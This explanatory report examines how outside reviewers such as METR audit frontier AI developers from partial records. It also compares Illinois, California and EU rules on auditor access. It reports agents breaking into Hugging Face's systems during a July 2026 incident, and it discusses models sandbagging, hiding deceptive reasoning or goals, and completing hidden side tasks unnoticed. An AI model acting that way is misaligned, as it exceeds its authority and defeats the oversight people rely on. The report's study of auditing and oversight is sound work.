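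*How to train your model organism* (2026) also reports mixed results from an experiment that planted biases in models in a clinical setting and had an AI agent look for them. For biases about race, all three white-box methods improved on queries alone. For biases about age, one method lowered the recovery score by 0.21. Queries worked better when a model's outputs stated its bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. This partly supports Casper and colleagues, because a bias that the outputs never state is harder to find by asking.

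Better access can also make a report look more thorough than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), audit reports written with white-box evidence cited an average of 10.13 pieces of evidence, compared with 3.87 for reports based on the model's visible behaviour. Reports in a control version still cited 9.65 pieces when the relevance of the white-box evidence was shuffled, so the number of technical citations is not a reliable measure of an audit's quality.

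These experiments compare two kinds of model access, and none tests how well an auditor does with documents alone. A bias that researchers planted may also be easier or harder to find than a natural one. The experiments provide little evidence about the further training that Casper and colleagues recommend for uncovering dormant skills. Still, the results are useful to a reviewer who has only documents and can ask for one more thing, because ordinary API access is easier for a company to grant than access to the weights and seems to provide a good part of the benefit.

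### When checking the method is better than a rerun

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that for some experiments an outsider can contribute more by examining the method than by repeating the work. Its example is gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company planned to publish. Once the weights were public, a malicious person could train the model further for biological or cyber attacks, so OpenAI tried to train it this way itself before the release to estimate how dangerous it could become.

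OpenAI then invited outside assessors, including METR, to review its methods and results. Over several weeks, it shared transcripts of the tests and details of the training. The assessors recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others. It explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such large experiments, so an independent attempt probably would not have revealed the worst case.

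This argument is stronger than it may first appear. An outside team with less computing power and experience would probably have produced a less dangerous model than the company did. If the team had then reported that the model posed little risk, its result would have been independent but more misleading than the company's own.

A rerun also repeats any flaw in the test's design. If the biology test in the announcement measures general knowledge of microbiology, an outsider who repeats it perfectly will get 31 per cent again and learn nothing more about weapons. A specialist who reads the questions may spot the problem in an hour. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that cybersecurity reviewers should ask whether hacking exercises test real offensive skills or only puzzle-solving. A rerun can only happen after the company has run the test, but the Forum adds that design reviews are most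 valuable early, while the company can still change it.

| Problem with the biology test | Would a method review find it? | Would a rerun find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The questions measure the wrong skill | Probably | No |
| The test leaves out an important step | Probably | No |
| Staff made a mistake when they ran it | No, unless it left a mark in the records | Probably |
| Small changes in wording alter the score | Rarely | Yes, if the outsider varies the wording |
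| The company reported a false score | Only if other records contradict it | Probably |

On the lower half of this table, the Forum states that a methodology review cannot catch errors in implementation or problems that emerge only when somebody runs the test. It also describes a "holistic review", in which outsiders examine the whole argument from test results to the decision to release. They may notice that the company has treated a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that the danger doesn't exist. But the Forum warns that the documents in this review, too, describe the intended design and not how it works in operation.

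In a test of worst-case danger, the errors that a method review misses could easily favour the company. If its staff trained the model badly, the model would look less dangerous than it could become. The assessors might find signs of poor training in the transcripts, but they could not tell from even an excellent plan how well the staff had carried it out.

OpenAI hopes to extend this approach to other cases where access or infrastructure makes outside testing impractical, or where no outside tests exist yet. There are two reasons to be cautious. First, anyone can download gpt-oss, so a well-equipped sceptic can repeat the experiment and prove OpenAI wrong, which nobody outside the company could do with a model whose weights stay private. Second, whether access is practical depends partly on the developer. A company that refuses to let outsiders use its model should not be able to cite that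 refusal as the reason a method review is enough.

The developer can also ease a shortage of computing power. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to receive enough of it to rerun tests, along with technical support from the company. According to the Forum, replication is expensive, models do not answer the same way every time, and copying a test exactly may require company secrets. For these reasons, outsiders usually repeat only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

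In a case like gpt-oss, assessors could combine the two approaches by reviewing the training method on paper and then running the biology questions themselves on the company's premises. Running the questions should cost far less than training the model to be dangerous, which the company would already have done. The assessors would have checked the score directly, and would depend on the company only for evidence of how hard it had tried to make the model dangerous.

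If the company allows only a review on paper, the assessors can still endorse the design of a test, provided they make clear who ran it: "We consider the test well designed for its purpose. The company ran it and reported a score of 31 per cent. We did not run the test or query the model."

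## What have reviews of AI developers concluded from partial records?

METR, one of the assessors that reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments from written materials, had to separate its opinion of a test from the company's account of the result. It has since reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and helped investigate a security incident at OpenAI, each time with some of the evidence missing.

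### OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments

According to METR, OpenAI initially gave the assessors an early draft of its paper on the experiments, a detailed description of the data and tasks it used to train models for harmful purposes, and transcripts of tests. Both the draft's results and the transcripts came from a different model, o4-mini. The assessors then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions.

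OpenAI also limited the advice it wanted to additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities. Each recommendation had to bear on catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. A two-month laboratory study would have been out of scope, however informative. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the company had assumed.

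METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot errors in laboratory instructions. An earlier model, o3, had outscored experts on every one of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. A flaw in this test could therefore affect whether OpenAI classified a model as "High", a level of dangerous capability in its safety framework. METR asked for extra checks on the test. An earlier version turned out to overstate performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

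OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table shows eight, five of them urgent. METR counted the sixth urgent one as only partly addressed, which may explain the difference.

That sixth recommendation was to state clearly which results would lead OpenAI to classify a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, meaning limits fixed in advance. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or the procedure it had used to register them.

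METR could see that OpenAI had improved its tests, but it could not compare the scores with the level OpenAI considered dangerous, which is a serious gap. It also had only OpenAI's word that the company set that level before it had the scores.

METR's evidence supported its conclusion, which covered what OpenAI had done about METR's recommendations and did not certify that the model was safe. For most of the urgent items, METR cited OpenAI's published paper, so "implemented" means only that the paper describes the change, not that METR checked how well staff carried it out.

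METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to approve the review before publication. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it made one material edit. It had mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft when discussing the thresholds. OpenAI, which considers its drafts confidential, asked METR to remove the reference. A footnote discloses the edit, so readers know where something is missing but cannot tell whether the draft revealed more or less about the thresholds than the final paper.

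### The assurance checklist

A low score on a test of hacking skills would be misleading if the company had trained the model to hide those skills, or if its own engineers had a tool that made the model much better at hacking.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to address such possibilities in what it called an assurance checklist. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The public evaluation omitted the checklist's exact wording. Sato, who answered readers' questions about the evaluation, listed this omission among the redactions and said none had affected the conclusions.

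METR later published the full text of a similar checklist that it had sent to Anthropic, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For each statement, the company had to say whether it could confirm it and briefly explain its answer. The statements include these, in simpler words:

- The company did not train the model in a way that would silently reduce the abilities under review.
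- It knows of no reason why the model's chain of thought would look misleadingly innocent. In particular, it did not penalise the model for writing out thoughts about deception.
- Nobody saw the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, and the company ran monitoring that should have caught this.
- The company has not kept back any tool or setting that gives access to further abilities.
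- It knows of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be.

The main advantage of a checklist over a summary is that the reviewer chooses the topics. An employee who drafts slides can leave out an awkward fact without writing anything false. If a checklist covers that fact, the company has to admit it, give a false answer or decline to confirm the statement.

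As another safeguard, METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that an engineer who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check for misrepresentations. A reviewer who wants both should probably hold the interviews first.

The answers are still written representations, and some of the statements cover only what the company knows. A company that never looked for a problem can honestly say that it knows of none. The statement about underperformance is better because the company is also asked to confirm that it looked.

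When METR later evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used such answers openly, publishing a table that set each of its key assumptions beside OpenAI's summarised assertion. For example, METR assumed that the model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety work at OpenAI, and OpenAI asserted that it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation functions. METR stated that it had not independently verified the assertions and had assumed they were true.

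METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessor with respect to the dangers of AI systems greatly speeding up AI research and surviving independently of humans. METR had also run its own tests and read the model's reasoning, so its conclusion did not depend on the assertions alone. Readers who distrust an assertion can see which assumption would fail without it. The last row is less helpful because it records only that OpenAI shared confidential information about the assumptions behind METR's forecast.

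Answers also go out of date. METR (2026) reports that by June 2026, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI was supplying updated answers to a newer questionnaire.

### Anthropic's pilot report in 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published their report with an internal review and an external review by METR.

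METR received much more information for this review than for its gpt-oss review. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted versions of the report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. Anthropic also completed the checklist and answered follow-up questions on five subjects, in writing and in calls. It let METR talk to Apollo Research, another testing organisation, about an early version of the model.

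One of the checklist answers turned out to be unreliable. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down, which makes its written reasoning weaker evidence. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

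METR does not explain how the first answer came about. Miscommunication within Anthropic seems likelier than a lie, because the company itself found the contrary evidence once somebody asked. The first answer was specific enough to check, whereas the same questions might not have exposed a problem with a vague assurance that "the reasoning is trustworthy". METR then used the corrected answer in one of its main criticisms, that the model might be able to hide bad goals without spelling them out.

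Interviews contributed less than METR had planned. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could privately contact them and other employees to arrange one-to-one conversations, but it managed to interview only one person before publishing. That employee's beliefs did not substantially contradict the checklist answers, but one interview does little to verify statements about how a whole company trains its models.

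METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power went into training Opus 4 than earlier models. These estimates, which Anthropic redacted from the public report, supported the claim that the new model was not dramatically more capable.

METR assessed how extensive the redactions were, whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they were material to METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions relatively small and justified on balance, and confirmed that the public version marked each one where it occurred. It recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted information about differences between models. The final version stated that Anthropic had given METR an estimate, and it included some details about how Opus 4.1 differed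 from Opus 4.

Readers still have to trust METR on computing power, just as METR had to trust Anthropic. Readers also cannot see the checklist answers, because METR could publish only the questions.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low but disagreed with some of the reasoning. The final version of its review listed nine minor and three significant issues, down from 17 and six in an earlier draft. I think the evidence METR saw supports the low-risk conclusion well, but it is less secure as a conclusion about the models themselves, because METR could not verify some of that evidence and its readers cannot examine it.

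### The Opus 4.6 review

Anthropic published another sabotage report in 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the company supplied five passages it had cut from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

METR again reported on each redaction. It thought Anthropic had appropriately labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, although one of the four was just commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave "public safety reasons" for the fifth, which METR thought should read "public safety and operational security reasons". METR believed Anthropic could publish part of one redacted passage with little downside. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

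Much of the useful information was in private correspondence between METR and Anthropic. METR marked some of its objections "resolved by private correspondence", so readers can see that Anthropic settled them but often cannot see how. For instance, METR wanted to know why the new model refused fewer requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic gave it some information about the cause, and METR dropped the objection.

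The private information Anthropic gave METR did not always help the company. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing hidden side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

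METR says it did not review whether Anthropic should have included each piece of this correspondence in the public report. Its favourable statement about redactions therefore covers only the five marked cuts, not everything the company knew and left out.

Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of METR's review, and METR published reviews of both versions. In the second review, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) also promised another update if the final public text contained changes that materially affected its opinion. Publishing both reviews preserves a record of what Anthropic claimed before it revised the report.

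METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. It also said it would have been less confident overall if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Relying on this outside evidence was reasonable, but it means that METR's agreement does not show how good Anthropic's own evidence was.

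### A conclusion that the evidence did not establish

METR made that distinction much clearer in its next review. It examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research, including research on AI. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

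The public report said that none of the 16 believed it could. Five had initially given other answers, and Anthropic had contacted them individually. METR wrote in its March review that all five then changed their answers to no, but it later learned from Anthropic that one had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) therefore criticised the company for counting a missing response as a negative one.

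METR had access to unredacted text but still repeated a wrong count. The error was small, but METR did not notice it until it asked about the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says METR had no reason to expect that these conversations had put strong pressure on the five employees, and notes in the same sentence that METR saw only summaries of them.

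A bigger problem was the wording of the survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50 per cent", so somebody who thought the chance was 1 per cent would have ticked the same box as somebody who thought it was 49 per cent. Even if every employee had chosen that option, the result could not have shown that the risk was very low. The survey's title and wording also hinted at the answer the company expected.

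METR could see these flaws because Anthropic gave it the list of questions. From the published summary alone, it could have criticised the small sample but not the choice of boxes.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, even though it called the company's evidence inadequate. METR's own tests supported that conclusion, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. METR said that without this outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information and might have rated some of its objections as critical.

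This seems right for a model that is already on sale. A reviewer of an unreleased model would have no such public record, so she could not reach a conclusion from the same survey. METR's wording is worth copying in either case because, unlike a bare "we agree," it distinguishes whether the claim is true from whether the company has shown it.

### The July 2026 investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders from AI safety non-profits investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

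The investigators at first had two days in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and they used the extra visits to examine more data and run more experiments because the earlier data had been too limited. They focused on the week of 7 to 13 July. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the whole incident lasted about two months. Fortune (2026) reports that the scope also excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either.

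The reviewers also had more material than they could read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents with much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that these agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Wijk told reporters that the models used for the analysis, which were similar to those involved in the incident, often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning too readily.

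The investigators had the original records but, in effect, had to work largely from summaries of them. They could check the summaries against the originals, which a reviewer with only twelve slides cannot do, but six days left little time for this. A model with the same tendencies as the agents under investigation may also miss the same things they would.

The report begins by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted no information from the text that was important to the conclusions. This is useful, but it gives no assurance about records that the investigators never saw.

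Because of these limits, the report can support conclusions only about the agents' behaviour in the week the team studied. It cannot show whether that week was typical or whether anything more serious happened before or after it. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI's own report covered the full two months in less depth, so the public has mainly the company's account for most of that time.

### Objections to the terms, and replies

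Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. Fortune reports that he compared the arrangement to a plane-crash inquiry in which the wreckage is gone and investigators have only days to read the records.

An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in The Indian Express, replied that the company had invited the outside researchers into its offices and let them return when the first visit proved too short. A company determined to hide the facts would probably not have let them return. OpenAI also said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so a later investigator might still be able to examine it. None of this answers the complaint about scope, because more days would have helped the investigators understand only the chosen week.

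In a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked why the company had provided data for only a limited period, whether it had denied METR and Redwood anything they requested, and whether they had received unrestricted access to the logs for the whole operation. He wrote after other researchers had reported related activity that lasted for weeks. His questions were partly prompted by press reports and do not establish that OpenAI refused a request.

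Only a published list of requests and refusals would show whether OpenAI withheld logs that the investigators had asked for or whether both sides had agreed from the start on one week of logs.

According to The Decoder, METR itself wants a more thorough process, in which companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including how the agents' "motives" arose from training. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out or at least review these investigations.

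In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objected that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property and will choose which employees Apollo may interview.

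One of Apollo's terms improves on interviews alone. Apollo may not publish information from staff conversations unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Without independent evidence, OpenAI can keep a finding out of the report by declining to attest, but Apollo can then tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

### What each review left open

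| Review | What the reviewer could say | What it declined to say |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss experiments, 2025 | OpenAI had implemented five of six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth | Whether OpenAI should publish the weights |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | The model posed low risk in two areas, assuming that OpenAI's statements were true | That it had verified those statements |
| Anthropic's pilot report, 2025 | Sabotage risk was low, and the redactions were justified on balance | What Anthropic had answered on the checklist |
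| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 2026 | Sabotage risk was very low but not negligible | That the model could not hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests |
| Automated research, 2026 | The risk was very low, in light of outside evidence | That Anthropic's report had established this |
| OpenAI incident, July 2026 | How the agents behaved, mostly in one week | Whether the same held for the rest of the two months |

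In the first five reviews, METR drew broader conclusions as it gained more ways to check a company's claims. It could agree with Anthropic about overall risk because it had read hidden passages, pressed for details and tested the models itself. It had fewer ways to check the claims about gpt-oss, and limited its conclusions to its own recommendations. The incident report is an exception because the investigators had direct access to original records but could use it to examine only a small part of the question.

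The companies also had some control over what METR published. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the gpt-oss and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reports, and Anthropic could veto both 2026 reviews of its work. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts access to the models and free use of them, which a company could withdraw. METR says it wants future agreements to limit a company's control to redactions.

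A veto over publication makes the public record harder to interpret even if it is never used, because readers do not know whether less favourable reviews exist. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR announce its review of the reports while the work was under way. If METR announces a review that is never published, outsiders can at least ask what happened to it.

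## Do AI laws and agreements give auditors a right to full documents?

METR reviewed Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement, so the companies could decide what to show it. Auditors will have a stronger position under Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 2028, the act requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year and provide the materials the auditor needs.

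No other US state has such a rule for AI developers. California enacted two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to undergo an audit or show an auditor anything. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require audits either, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers covered by the New York law must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law firm points out that they write this policy themselves.

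The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models and test the models. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives private auditors access to the records of the largest online platforms and search engines.

| Law | Who can demand documents | Access to the model | Penalty for refusing | What the report must disclose about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
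| Illinois SB 315 | The auditor whom the developer hires | Not mentioned | Arguably up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Nothing specific |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Not mentioned | None | Material gaps in evidence and access |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No audit report required |
| EU Digital Services Act | The auditor whom the platform hires | All relevant data and premises | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | What the auditor could not audit, and why |

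### What an Illinois auditor may read

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that auditors receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The audit duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

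Suppose the reviewer who received twelve slides becomes such an auditor and asks again for the ninety-page risk assessment. The guarantee about unredacted versions entitles her only to an unredacted summary, because the developer has to publish only a summary of its risk assessment with each new model. To get the full assessment, she has to argue that it is "reasonably necessary".

She has a good argument. The Act prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and she can't tell whether the published summary is misleading without reading the assessment behind it. But the Act doesn't name anyone to settle the matter quickly if the developer disagrees.

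The developer can't refuse to show the auditor the assessment just because it is secret. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer may require the auditor to read it on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, and accept restrictions on taking notes or copies. The auditor's right is therefore closer to reading the assessment under supervision than to receiving a full copy. Unlike the FTC's order on Facebook, the Act has no exception for legally privileged documents, though a developer's lawyers would probably argue that ordinary privilege still applies.

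A strict limit on note-taking could undermine the audit. Auditors need a record of what they read to support their conclusions, and the Act requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Legislators presumably expected auditors to keep some notes, because they exempted auditors' notes and work papers from freedom-of-information requests in case the state obtains them.

The Act limits the audit to one section, which deals with the developer's safety framework, its published reports and the accuracy of its statements. This is narrower than *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests when it describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers fall outside that section. An auditor could still examine how the developer handles incidents,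 because the framework has to cover that, but the developer might reasonably question whether the auditor needs its correspondence with the state.

### Does the Illinois right include the model?

The Act does not mention access to the model, so the auditor would have to argue that the model is one of the "materials" she needs. For many checks she would struggle to show this. If the framework requires a biology test before every release, the test log is better evidence that staff ran the test each time than anything she could learn by querying the model.

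The auditor has a stronger case for seeing full documents when she checks whether the developer's public statements are true. If the developer has announced that its filters block dangerous requests, she can't confirm this from records alone. However, the ban on false statements doesn't cover statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. She may therefore only need to find out what the managers knew when they made the announcement, which their emails and test results could show.

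An auditor could probably complete an Illinois audit without querying the model, which would put the audit below AAL-1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. In 2028, "independently audited under Illinois law" would therefore not necessarily mean that an outsider tested anything.

### What happens if an Illinois developer refuses

The Act's list of violations that can lead to a civil penalty includes failing to have a third party perform the required audit, but not refusing to hand over materials. The state's attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary materials is not the audit the Act requires. The developer could reply that it hired an auditor, who wrote a report, and that legislators would have listed refusals separately if they had wanted to penalise them. The attorney general seems to have the better argument, since the right of access is in the same subsection as the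 audit duty, but no court has considered the question.

Even if the attorney general won, the penalty would be small. It can't exceed $1 million for a first violation, about the price of an AAL-2 audit, or $3 million for each later one. The auditor can't sue under the Act, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

He also has to learn of the refusal, and an employee might tell him. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Act's whistleblower protections as stronger than California's. The Act's anonymous reporting process could help expose a hidden file.

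 As Davis Wright Tremaine explains, the developer must also send its officers and directors summaries of these reports every quarter.

The Act forbids a developer to punish safety staff for reporting violations to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not mention reports to the auditor. An engineer who knows that a manager removed a file from the auditor's folder is clearly protected if he tells the attorney general, but would have to look to other laws for protection if he told the auditor.

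### What the Illinois report must disclose

The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. She must also describe her methods and "the nature of the information reviewed". The Act does not expressly require her to list what she requested but did not receive.

A careful auditor would list it anyway, because the auditing standards she has to follow generally require it. But the Act does not name a particular set. It also does not provide for an auditor who can't tell whether the developer complied. Under ISA 705 she might have to disclaim an opinion, and it is unclear whether the developer would then have met its duty to obtain an audit.

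The developer, not the auditor, publishes the report, and has 30 days to put a redacted copy and a high-level summary on its website. It may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. The developer would find it hard to justify, on any of these grounds, redacting a statement that it did not show the auditor its test log.

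The summary is riskier, as Wirecard's announcement about KPMG's report showed. A developer could summarize "we could not determine whether the company complied" as "the auditor found no violations". This might be illegal, at least in Illinois, because the Act bans misleading statements about compliance with the framework.

State officials also receive the redacted version, and if they ask for more, the Act still entitles them only to a redacted version. So they may be unable to check whether the redactions were justified.

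### California's rules on auditors

California's AB 1405 has the disclosure rule that Illinois lacks. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must describe anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access available to them. An earlier draft had no such requirement.

The law applies to audits of the controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, only auditors registered with the state may carry out these audits. Licensed accountants can follow their own professional standards for the report instead, as long as they cover the same subjects.

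However, the auditor only has to give her report to the company she audited, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it. The auditor can also lose her registration if she fails to report a gap, while the company that caused the gap faces no penalty under this law.

The two states' rules could work well together. California already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework much like the one Illinois will require. If a developer hired one registered auditor to check compliance with both states' laws, she could use her right under Illinois law to demand the documents, and California's rule would require her to disclose any gaps.

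California's other new law, SB 813, gives the state until 1 January 2028 to set up a way of designating expert auditors, called independent verification organizations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly leaves developers free not to hire one. A developer might still do so, because an audit to a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if somebody sues the developer over harm from its AI system. That doesn't necessarily give the developer a reason to show the auditor every document.

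GovBuddy's page on SB 813 also shows why auditors ask for original documents. Its summary describes a new state commission on AI safety, but the law printed below it does not create one. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that the commission was in an earlier draft.

More audit duties may follow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a draft federal law that would require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors. Illinois would let developers follow a federal law instead of its own only if the federal law required substantially equivalent or stricter audits.

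### The European Union's two approaches

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audits with those under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA is more specific on several points that Illinois leaves open. Platforms must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises, answer their questions, and not hamper the audit. The auditor gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If she could not audit something or reach an opinion, she must explain the circumstances and the reasons.

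This last rule would help the Illinois auditor who never received the test log. She could describe the refusal without having to declare whether the company complied, and the company could not complain that describing it went beyond her task.

A platform may remove confidential information from the public version of a DSA audit report, but it must then send the complete report to regulators and explain the removals. That seems better than the Illinois arrangement, because regulators can check whether a redaction protects confidential information or just hides something embarrassing.

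The AI Act gives similar powers to a regulator instead of an auditor. The European Commission can demand the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If this information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. These powers took effect in August 2026.

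A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion for refusing the Commission, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. But a private reviewer has no right to use the Commission's powers or to see what it obtains. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models commits the companies that sign it to use independent outside evaluators in some cases, with exceptions, such as when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

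### Access by agreement

Where no law applies, an auditor's access to documents depends on its contract. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on security grounds, while an Illinois developer could cite security only to restrict how the auditor reads a document. However, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to attest to a finding, and Illinois does not expressly require its auditors to disclose refusals.

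A contract can also give auditors access to the model, which Illinois does not guarantee. But the developer can decline to renew the contract. Nobody could compel OpenAI to honour the parts of Sam Altman's September pledge that were not in its contracts.

### Is a legal right worth the cost?

The best argument for a legal right to full documents is that it applies to every large developer. No developer then looks worse than its competitors just because it opened its files, which is what happened to Cedar in the five-company example. An auditor with a legal right also has less need to let the company approve her report in exchange for access.

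The auditor would not be fully independent, because an Illinois developer chooses its own auditor. The developer is not allowed to tie the auditor's fee to the results, but the Act does not stop it from hiring a less demanding auditor the following year.

Security is the most serious objection to giving auditors full documents, because a leaked risk assessment could help somebody make a weapon. Having auditors read the documents on the company's premises reduces this risk considerably but makes the audit somewhat worse. It would be sensible to let only one specialist on the audit team read the few pages with the most dangerous details and tell the others only whether those pages support the company's conclusion.

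Employees who know that an auditor will read their messages may write less candidly, or send every worrying result to a lawyer in the hope of making it privileged. Some of this will probably happen, but companies still need written records to run complicated tests.

The burden looks modest for companies of this size. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue at most 0.12 per cent of that revenue. Staff time would add to this cost, as would separate audits for several states if their requirements diverged.

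The auditor's costs may be a bigger obstacle. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI provided for free. A right to every document is of little use to an auditor who can't afford to read them all, and an auditor who relies on the developer to pay has a new reason to stay on good terms with it. Latham & Watkins also expects few firms to qualify at first, since financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience.

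A right to read full documents under supervision seems worth having for developers as large as those the Illinois law covers. Most of the security risk comes from copies leaving the building, which the law does not require. The case for a general right to test models is less clear, because testing needs more computing power and specialist skill. Ordinary API access would be a reasonable minimum, since companies already sell it to customers.

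Legislators could easily fix the Illinois law's main weaknesses by naming refusal as a violation, appointing someone to settle disputes about what is "reasonably necessary", and copying California's rule on disclosing gaps. Until then, a private reviewer can ask for similar terms in her contract: "The auditor may read, in full, all materials reasonably necessary for her conclusions. Her report will list every document the company declined to show her, and the company may not redact that list."
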